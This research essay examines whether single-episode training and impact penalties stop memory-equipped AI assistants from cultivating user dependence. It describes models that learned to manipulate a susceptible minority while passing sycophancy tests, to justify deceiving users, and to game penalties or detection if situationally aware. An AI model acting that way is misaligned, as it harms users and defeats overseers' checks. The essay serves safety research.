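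In the therapy setting, the researchers then reduced the share of users who rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else sensible advice. It could tell them apart by background notes attached to their messages, which listed traits such as gullibility or overdependence on the chatbot. The result held even when the notes did not mention gullibility.

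This targeting made the problem hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

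The conversations ended after one or two turns, so this training could not reward an investment in a later conversation. It still produced manipulation, which fits Farquhar and colleagues' admission that MONA can't prevent single-step hacks. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, though they attribute this to unstable training.

The experiment does not demonstrate cultivation. The simulated users never came back, so their dependence couldn't grow, and the model exploited users who were already overdependent. Williams and colleagues also concede that parts of the setup are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that consistently fails.

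A memory feature could supply the missing step. As the weekly user comes to rely more on the assistant, her stored profile may start to resemble the notes on the susceptible users, and a model trained this way might then treat her as one of them. Williams and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest that users could, even inadvertently, train a model to behave harmfully only towards people with their profile.

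### Evidence from real people

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that measured both how people rated a conversation and how willing they were to return. In the live version, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's actions as reasonable and justified for some participants, and as unreasonable and unjustified for the rest.

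People who talked to the agreeable version rated the quality of its replies 9% higher, trusted it 8–9% more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They became more convinced that they had been right, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In a second experiment, 804 people each imagined themselves in a dilemma from an online forum and read a single reply. The differences in rated quality and willingness to return were again 9% and 13%.

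If that holds outside the laboratory, a longer horizon won't discourage agreement the way it discourages clickbait, which eventually drives readers away. Agreement gets a better rating today and seems to make people more willing to come back, so both short and long horizons reward it.

However, the comparison was between the agreeable model and one that condemned what the person had done, so part of the gap may come from people disliking harsh judgment. A model that listened without taking sides might have scored as well as the agreeable one. Cheng and colleagues also recorded what people expected to do after one conversation, which is weak evidence of dependence. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial is better evidence, since their friendlier models earned higher ratings for engagement and also produced more attachment.

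User ratings can discourage harm only if users notice it before rating the conversation. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations in which people had visibly adopted false beliefs received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Conversations in which people had acted against their own values received a much lower share, probably because many of those users had already expressed regret. Dependence that builds up over months resembles the first group, because users rarely regret it during any one conversation.

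*Position* (2026), a position paper on language models and well-being, draws a similar conclusion about training data. It argues that asking people which of two replies is better within a single session puts too much weight on making the user feel better immediately, even at the expense of later outcomes. The paper doesn't test this by experiment, but OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o update describes much the same failure in a real product.

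Researchers have also begun to test for the behavior directly. *CoMPASS* (2026) is a benchmark of long conversations in which the user is isolated, becomes almost totally dependent on the chatbot, and treats it as one of the most important relationships in their life. It measures whether the chatbot encourages this. The conversations are deliberately extreme, so a model could pass and still encourage the weekly user to stop checking her figures.

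The second step in the case for myopic training holds only if cultivating dependence generally lowers immediate reward. Agreement, warmth and doing the user's work for her are common exceptions, because they can build dependence while pleasing her right away. Not everything that pleases her has this effect, since a clear explanation may earn a high rating and leave her better able to manage alone.

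### Goals that reach past the episode

The other possibility is that the model develops a goal that extends beyond the conversation. Carlsmith distinguishes two sources of such goals. A goal may arise because pursuing it earned enough reward in training. Or gradient descent may create a long-term goal because a model with one would score better by behaving well in training so that it could achieve the goal later.

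Carlsmith's main reason to expect the first kind is that goals don't come with time limits by default. If a model has five minutes to solve a math problem, it may learn to care whether the problem gets solved, and that concern need not end after five minutes. An assistant trained to help with money might learn to want its user's finances to be in order. It could then encourage her to keep consulting it because that seems good for her, without wanting power.

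It is also unclear how a model would measure time. Carlsmith points out that it might count tokens or simulated steps instead of days, and that a user can wait a long time between messages. For an assistant with a memory feature, next week's conversation may be only a few hundred tokens away. A goal that seemed to cover one short exchange could therefore extend over months.

The model might also start with a jumble of habits and impulses and later reflect on what it "really wants". Some people have arrived at very long-term goals that way. Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on this comparison, since many people never reflect like that, and those who do often choose short-term goals.

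However, training penalizes goals beyond the episode whenever pursuing them lowers reward. A model given five minutes to solve a problem would score badly if it spent them writing a letter urging future generations to solve it. Developers can also create such trade-offs deliberately. For example, they can offer a model that wants gold coins a choice between some coins now and more after the episode, and train it to take the coins now.

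This works best before the model has *situational awareness*, meaning it understands that it is a model in training. Afterwards, a model with a long-term goal might take the coins now so that training doesn't change its goal.

The second source, in which training creates a long-term goal for the sake of good behavior, requires a model that already has this awareness and a path of tiny changes that each improve the reward. Carlsmith doubts that such a path usually exists. He compares it to turning a man who mainly wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the distant future by slightly adjusting a few connections in his brain. But he doesn't rule it out, because people's intuitions about what small steps can achieve are unreliable, as when people claimed that eyes could not have evolved.

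The penalty on wasted effort is a good argument against the letter-writer, but a much weaker one against cultivation. An assistant that agrees with its user, or does her budget for her, can earn a high rating while also serving a long-term goal. If cultivation doesn't reduce reward within the conversation, training creates no pressure to remove a goal that favors it.

Carlsmith's case rests on thought experiments, and the results from Williams and colleagues are only loosely relevant to it. When they let a trained model reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often showed a willingness to deceive people for their ultimate benefit. Taken literally, this reasoning expresses concern for what happens after the conversation, even though the model was trained on single replies. But Williams and colleagues call it motivated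 reasoning, because the model found a justification for whatever training had rewarded. They also warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

### How such a model could pass every penalty

Suppose an assistant has forty conversations with the same user, and in each it can choose between two replies that earn the same rating. One adds 0.01 to her trust a few days later, and the other adds nothing. A model that picks at random will raise her trust by about 0.20 in total. A model whose goal is to keep her relying on it will always pick the first reply and raise her trust by 0.40. The penalty is 0 for both models in every conversation, because her trust rises only after the conversation ends. Even if it rose during the conversation, 0.01 would be well below the limit of 0.10 used earlier.

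The model with the goal can get this result without deceiving anyone, just by choosing between replies that receive the same reward and penalty. If it also has situational awareness, it has a further reason to avoid influence that the penalty would detect, since detection could lead the developer to retrain it.

Near-ties of this kind seem to be common. Sharma and colleagues had a Claude model draft 3,600 conversations that might lead an assistant to give a disempowering reply, such as a direct verdict on a question of values that users should settle for themselves, and kept the 360 most likely to do so. They generated 32 replies to each and selected the best using a *preference model*, which predicts what people would prefer and supplies reward during training. This one was meant to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting more strongly for high scores changed the overall share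 of disempowering replies little, though the model may have favored such replies on some prompts and rejected them on others.

### Telling the two explanations apart

Both models in the example pass the penalty and both make the user more dependent, so a developer would need experiments to find out why. The clearest experiment would change only what the model is told about whether the user will return. Williams and colleagues used this kind of comparison for a different purpose when they gave a trained model two users who differed only in their character traits.

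| What the experimenter changes | If dependence is a by-product | If the model has a goal beyond the episode |
|---|---|---|
| The user will return next week, or this is her last conversation | Much the same replies | More cultivation if she will return |
| She will return, but to another company's assistant | Much the same replies | Less cultivation if the model wants influence for itself, little change if it only wants her to do well |
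| Further training lowers the rating of cultivating replies | Cultivation fades | Cultivation fades, or continues where the model expects no further training |

Neither Williams and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues varied whether the model expected its user to come back, so their results can't settle the question.

Graders of the first comparison would have to look for behavior that increases dependence without helping the user, such as discouraging her from calling her accountant, and ignore a friendly "see you next week". Language models learn from what people write, and people behave differently towards someone they expect to see again. For example, a tutor who will see a pupil next week has good reason to leave some material for the next lesson.

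A model with situational awareness might also recognize the test and behave well in both versions. If the replies really are the same, that is evidence against a long-term goal but only weak evidence that the user is safe. An assistant that cultivates her as a by-product would also reply the same way in both versions, and she could end up just as dependent.

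## Charging for effects beyond the episode

A penalty that stops when the conversation ends misses the trust that grows afterwards, whether that trust is a by-product or something the model aims for. Designers could instead penalize the assistant for later effects, or remove its incentive to cause them. Several published methods do one or the other, but their tests used gridworlds and simulated news feeds, so applying them to the weekly user requires some extrapolation.

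### Rewarding what remains possible

The future-task reward that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020 starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may want something else done in the same place later. The agent imagines finishing its task and starting another from the state it has left behind, with no reset in between. Each imagined task i is to reach one goal state. If the best route from state s takes Nᵢ(s) steps, the agent receives

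β · Σᵢ F(i) · γ^Nᵢ(s)

when its present task ends. F(i) is the probability of task i, and β sets the weight of the whole term. An agent that has broken a vase gets nothing for any imagined task that needs the vase.

Used alone, this reward favors building a user's trust, and it also made a gridworld agent take the sushi away from the customer, since a later task might need it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore work out the state s′ that the agent would have reached by doing nothing from the start, and count each task at the lower of two values:

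min(γ^Nᵢ(s), γ^Nᵢ(s′))

With this filter, the exact method avoided side effects and left the sushi alone in every gridworld small enough for it to run on. A neural network approximation could handle a larger puzzle, but it still caused about one side effect per episode there, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

The filter removes the reward for gaining trust but adds no penalty for it. Suppose the user would carry out a request with probability 0.20 if the assistant had done nothing, and 0.25 after a good tip. The filter uses the lower value, which is 0.20 with or without the tip, so the tip doesn't change the reward. Krakovna and colleagues show that, in deterministic worlds, the filtered reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability, which ignores gains.

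A designer could extend the idea by imagining tasks that the user does alone. If the user's chance of completing a budget unaided fell from 0.9 to 0.6 over a year, the reward would fall too. But this reward would not measure her trust, and it would give the assistant a reason to make her practice when she only wants the budget done.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give a theoretical reason to value future tasks. They model a designer who will reveal the true goal at some unknown time. If the chance of this is p at every step, the agent's best policy until then maximizes a reward of

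(1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V(s)]

where R(s) is the immediate reward, V(s) is the most the agent could achieve from state s, and both averages run over the possible goals. They warn that an agent that shares the world with people might use the abilities it has preserved to prevent them from correcting it.

*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) shows how foresight can help a simulated robot when the world doesn't reset between tasks. A planner that considered one task at a time left a block where the next task didn't allow it, so the robot had to move it again. The anticipatory planner did slightly more work at first to put the block out of the way, because it took the work of later tasks into account. Myopic training is meant to prevent an agent from considering that later work.

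### A running account for each user

Another fix is to keep an account for each user, with a baseline set when she first uses the assistant. In the trust example, the baseline stays at 0.20 and the balance reaches 0.60 after twelve conversations.

If the charge is proportional to the balance, it discourages a further increase in trust no more than a fresh baseline does. The user's trust is already 0.75 when the twelfth conversation begins. Raising it to 0.80 adds 0.05 to the balance, just as it would if the baseline had moved up to 0.75.

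A fixed baseline makes it possible to limit the total, or to charge more for each increase as the balance grows. If the charge is the square of the balance, the first increase adds 0.0025 and the twelfth adds 0.0575, or 23 times as much.

The other benefit is that the assistant can lower its balance by undoing its influence. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must open a door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Stepwise inaction with a rollout penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, but the penalty is the same whether or not it then closes the door. A baseline that runs from the start gives it a reason to close the door. An account would likewise give the assistant a reason to teach the user to check its figures, whereas a moving baseline penalized that teaching.

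However, first contact is a starting-state baseline, which brings back the incentive to interfere. If a friend praises the assistant and the user's trust rises by 0.10, the assistant could reduce its penalty by contradicting the friend. To avoid this, the designers would have to estimate how much she would trust the assistant if she had never used it, and that estimate becomes less reliable every month. The record of her baseline also has to carry over from one login to the next. Otherwise, her current trust becomes the baseline when she creates a new login, and the assistant has a reason to encourage her to create one.

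### The same assistant without its memory

To measure the influence of stored notes, designers can easily compare the assistant's answer with the one it gives to the same question without the notes. This would show that the note about college fees raised the chance of agreement by 0.10, and it avoids using silence as the baseline.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) made such comparisons with people, but measured preference rather than influence. Participants supplied their own ChatGPT queries and personal memories, then chose between a reply that used the memories and one from the same model without them. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the reply with memory 38.7% of the time and the reply without it 41.9% of the time. The researchers had selected pairs in which memory made a large difference, so these figures don't describe everyday use. Automatic judges favored the replies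 with memory substantially more often than the participants did. A developer who computes the penalty with another language model should therefore first check its judgments against people's.

This comparison misses what the user herself remembers. She may trust both versions equally after forty weeks, and then the difference is zero. The assistant can also avoid the penalty by getting her to repeat personal details in the chat, where they count as her input instead of stored memory.

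### Penalizing a shift in preferences

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) penalizes changes in users' preferences. It represents a user's preferences as a list of numbers u and each item of content as a list x, so that uᵀx measures how much she values the item. A model trained on past choices predicts how her preferences would change under a new recommender.

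They didn't try to define good preferences. Instead, they chose two "safe" reference points: the preferences she started with, and those she would have developed if a recommender had shown her content at random. They call the second kind of change her natural shift. The recommender then trained on the sum

uₜᵀxₜ + u₀ᵀxₜ + (uₜ^natural)ᵀxₜ

with equal weights. An item scores well only if she would have valued it without the recommender's influence too. The table gives total scores in their simulation, where a short-horizon system optimized only the present step.

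| Training | Value by her current preferences | Sum of all three |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, with penalty | 6.20 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 16.05 |

The penalty greatly reduced the shift under long-horizon training, with some loss of engagement. The penalized systems were trained on the sum, which partly explains their higher totals in the last column. Carroll and colleagues also built the simulation so that a long-horizon system would benefit from changing its users. The short-horizon system without a penalty still pushed preferences in the same direction, but less strongly.

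For an assistant, the hard part is finding an equivalent of random content, since random replies would be useless. One candidate is a user whose questions go to a different assistant each week. Penalizing every departure from the starting point could also produce a system that actively tries to keep preferences static, which Carroll and colleagues warn against. Such an assistant might discourage a user from learning about investing, because learning would change what she wants.

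### Removing the reason to influence her

Designers can try to remove the agent's reason for causing an effect instead of charging for it. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) divide the world into ordinary state and *delicate* state, such as a person's political beliefs, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. They score an action by the reward that would follow if the delicate state developed as it would have after some default action.

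In their illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent evaluates this plan as if the person were still on the path, finds that it earns nothing, and goes the long way.

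If an assistant's designers treat the user's trust as delicate, they calculate later ratings as if her trust hadn't changed. The reply that loses a point today and adds 4.5 points to later ratings by building trust then scores −1, as it would under myopic training. But the assistant can still plan ahead in other ways. If the reply also helps her refinance a loan, and the money she saves adds 2 points to later ratings, the total is +1, whereas myopic training would ignore those 2 points.

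The assistant would then give the reply for the sake of the loan, and her trust would grow anyway. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that unmotivated side effects are unlikely to harm it. They tested it in the simulated news service from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, where it slowed the drift in readers' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Some drift continued because readers in that simulation change under any recommender, even a random one. A user's trust probably isn't stable either, since agreement and warmth can build it even when the assistant isn't trying to.

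The path-specific method has other difficulties. When the person in the illustration falls into the river by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short way, and an assistant trained this way would be free to use whatever trust a user already had. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't identify the effect that the method needs, so designers must rely on a simulation or further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues also treated readers' loyalty as fair to build through good service, but the weekly user's loyalty is part of what worries the designers.

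### A stake in later conversations

The running account and the preference penalty conflict with myopic training. A charge for next week's trust can discourage this week's reply only if training gives the reply less credit when next week's trust turns out higher. The update then responds to next week, so the incentivized episode has grown to include it. In the diagrams used for MONA, the charge adds the path

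reply → her trust next week → charge

and with it a control incentive on her trust. The designers wanted the assistant to leave her trust alone, but they have given it a reason to manage her trust.

The assistant can also lower the charge by undermining trust it has earned. Suppose a good tip would raise a user's trust by 0.05, at a charge of 0.10. If the assistant adds a needless warning that it may be wrong, her trust rises by only 0.025. The warning cuts the charge by 0.05 and today's rating by 0.02, so the assistant gains 0.03. It could also drive away users with high balances, if their accounts close when they leave, or encourage users to say in surveys that they hardly rely on it. Training on today's rating alone would not reward any of these behaviors.

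The results from Carroll and colleagues fit this argument. With the same penalty, the long-horizon system achieved a much better total than the short-horizon one (16.05 against 12.90). Carroll and colleagues explain that a short-horizon system pursues the penalized objective greedily, so its behavior is somewhat arbitrary. To keep users close to the safe shifts over time, a system has to anticipate how they will change, and this ability also lets it steer them.

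A defender of long penalties can answer that this stake is small, because the assistant has nothing more to gain once a user's trust is back at the baseline, whereas an assistant rewarded for subscriptions always benefits from more loyalty. This difference makes an account much safer than a reward for retention. But the assistant would still practice predicting and steering one person's trust over months, so it would already have the skill it needed if the developer later added a reward for returning users.

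### Charging for a forecast

One way out is to charge for later effects before they happen. An overseer reads the reply and predicts how much it will change the user's trust over, say, the next year. If r is the reply's immediate reward and f(s, a) the forecast, the assistant trains on

r(s, a) − λ · f(s, a)

This is MONA's far-sighted approval with the sign reversed. The user's actual trust next week doesn't affect the reward, so the assistant has no incentive to change it, but it does have an incentive to make its replies look harmless to the forecaster.

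That becomes a serious weakness when forecasts are poor. Suppose an assistant has 32 possible replies with the same rating. Their true effects on trust vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the forecaster's errors vary with a standard deviation of 0.04. If both follow a bell curve and training favors the reply with the lowest forecast, that forecast will be about 0.09 below average but the reply's true effect only about 0.02 below, so most of the apparent improvement is forecasting error.

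One forecast in the preference experiments erred in the dangerous direction. Carroll and colleagues used their learned user model to train a long-horizon recommender without a penalty. The model estimated the recommender's total at 7.17, but the true total was 3.36. For the penalized version, the estimate was 15.15 and the true total was 15.52. The model still ranked the two correctly, so it would have flagged the right one. But its largest error was for the recommender that changed users most, and its data had come from other recommenders.

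A developer could improve the forecaster with data on what happened to earlier users. This is safer than penalizing the assistant directly for those outcomes, particularly if the data come from other assistants and the forecaster stays fixed during training. Those two conditions help keep later conversations from gradually affecting the reward again.

### Whose influence, and how much of it is deserved?

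Charging an assistant for a later effect requires knowing what caused it. If a user's trust rises by 0.20 in three months, part of the rise may come from the assistant's advice and part from its memory, her friends or the news. A developer can estimate the assistant's average contribution by randomly giving some users a different assistant, but detecting small effects requires large groups. The developer would need about 1,100 users in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a compliance rate of 0.20 from one of 0.25, with one request per person and the usual 5% significance level. The result would still be an average, so the developer couldn't use it to determine how much to charge to one user's account.

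To avoid penalizing deserved trust, the designers could charge only for trust that exceeds the assistant's record. If T is the chance that the user follows its advice and A is the share of its advice that is sound, the charge would be proportional to

max(T − A, 0)

With T at 0.80, an assistant that is right 90% of the time would incur no penalty, while one that is right 60% of the time would be penalized for the 0.20 by which T exceeds its accuracy, A. This is fairer, but the assistant could raise A by steering the user towards easy questions. The formula also doesn't account for dependence, since a user who relies on a perfectly accurate assistant may still forget how to manage without it.

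Refunds that reward the assistant for reducing a user's reliance encourage useful teaching, but they also reward deliberately clumsy advice. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish these cases by asking whether the effect being undone is part of the task. They suggest rewarding the agent for as long as the task remains done, so that undoing it loses reward. An assistant could earn reward for every month in which the user's finances were in order, so bad advice would reduce its reward. But this reward depends on later months, so it conflicts with myopic training too.

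### Penalties that give an agent reason to bind itself

Some impact penalties also make an agent want to restrict its own future actions. In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) concluded that this happens because penalties such as AUP depend on what the agent could achieve if it acted as well as possible, rather than because a stepwise baseline resets at every turn.

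If the deviation measure doesn't involve the agent's best possible actions, a penalty with a baseline of inaction from the start depends only on the current state and the time. With a stepwise inaction baseline, the penalty depends on the current and previous states. Either way, it is an ordinary reward function, and the agent gains nothing by restricting its own choices. But AUP's attainable values depend on which actions the agent has available, so if the agent removes some of its own future actions, those values and the penalty change.

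An assistant with a memory store could easily lower its impact penalty without changing how much the user trusts it. Suppose the penalty measures how often the assistant could get the user to carry out a request, and her trust has reached 0.80. The assistant could write a note telling later runs never to make requests. If they obey, the attainable value falls to 0, although she would still do what any other assistant asked in the same voice. A penalty on her measured trust would still register 0.80, which is a good reason to measure the user's condition directly instead of the assistant's abilities.

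Armstrong calls the remaining penalties only "kinda" consistent. An agent can remove an action, or it can put itself in a state where the action has the same effect as another one. These are nearly identical in practice, but only removing the action counts as a change in the agent's available actions.

### Measuring influence across linked sessions

None of these repairs can work well unless developers can measure how influence carries over. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) introduces a benchmark that links sessions, though its purpose is to test whether memory helps agents complete tasks. Each *arc* contains 4 to 6 episodes about the same people or systems. In one episode, a simulated customer might agree on a refund but tell the agent not to pay it yet. The amount may change in a later episode, and in another the agent is asked to pay the refund without being told the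 figure again.

Two safeguards ensure that any success depends on the earlier episodes. A *leak check* confirms that the needed fact doesn't appear in the later episode's inputs or in the initial state of the simulated world. *Delta scoring* counts a success only if the task is completed during that episode. Mishra and Mishra added this rule because agents that paid refunds early had made later episodes look successful. With both safeguards, agents without memory completed none of the dependent tasks in the main pilot. On tasks that needed a single fact, memory raised success by 55 to 100 percentage points.

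The agent didn't always use the facts it had in memory. When a fact had changed and the agent retrieved notes by similarity, it received the correct value in 55 episodes but acted on it in only 30. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes quoted the right refund and then declined to pay without a supervisor's confirmation. A test that measured only task success couldn't distinguish this caution from forgetting.

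*Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) traces the effects of individual memory entries. For each entry, the method records the text the agent received and what the agent could already see. A language model judge then decides whether later actions used the entry. Each entry has a *credit window*, the set of steps whose actions can be credited to it, and the judge follows the consequences of those actions to the end of the episode. If the agent already had the information or had planned the action, the entry gets no credit for that action.

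Across 8,000 coding episodes, the memory systems changed the solve rate by at most 0.4 percentage points. But tracing showed that some entries helped and a few misled the agent, though most were irrelevant. The agent still failed in 23.2% of the episodes where memory helped. Xu and colleagues describe their verdicts as observations of what happened, so the verdicts don't establish what the agent would have done without an entry.

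Both methods concern an agent's work on tasks. Neither measures a user's trust, but their designs could be adapted to do so. Participants would use an assistant once a week for six weeks, and the experimenter would vary how it behaved in the early sessions. A later session would include a harmless but unsound recommendation, and the experimenter would record whether participants checked it. The experimenter would use the leak check to ensure that nothing in that session reminded them of the assistant's past successes. People new to the assistant would get the same recommendation, to show how many accept it without any history.

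Delta scoring would need a change, because it discards whatever an agent inherits from earlier sessions, and inherited trust is what the experiment is looking for. Let aₖ be average trust at the start of session k and bₖ average trust at its end. The total change over six sessions is

b₆ − a₁ = Σ (bₖ − aₖ) + Σ (aₖ₊₁ − bₖ)

The first sum covers the six sessions, and the second covers the five gaps between them. If trust rises by 0.01 in each session and 0.04 in each gap, the total is 0.26, and a penalty computed inside each session covers only 0.06 of it. The experiment would therefore directly measure how much influence such a penalty misses.

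Each participant should receive only one unsound recommendation, at a randomly chosen point, and the experimenter should compare groups. Testing the same person repeatedly would spoil the result, because someone who catches one unsound recommendation will trust the next one less. About 50 people per group would be enough to detect a rise from 0.20 to 0.46, but locating the rise in a particular session or gap would take many more.

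The experimenter could also erase the assistant's memory before the final session for half of the participants. Any effect that remained in that half would be in the participants themselves, and the difference between the halves would show how much depended on that memory. The experimenter could separate the effect of advice from what participants had already decided, as Xu and colleagues do for agents, by having participants write down their plans before the assistant replied. Half could also do a final task without any assistant, and comparing them with people who had never used one would show whether they had lost the skill to do it alone.
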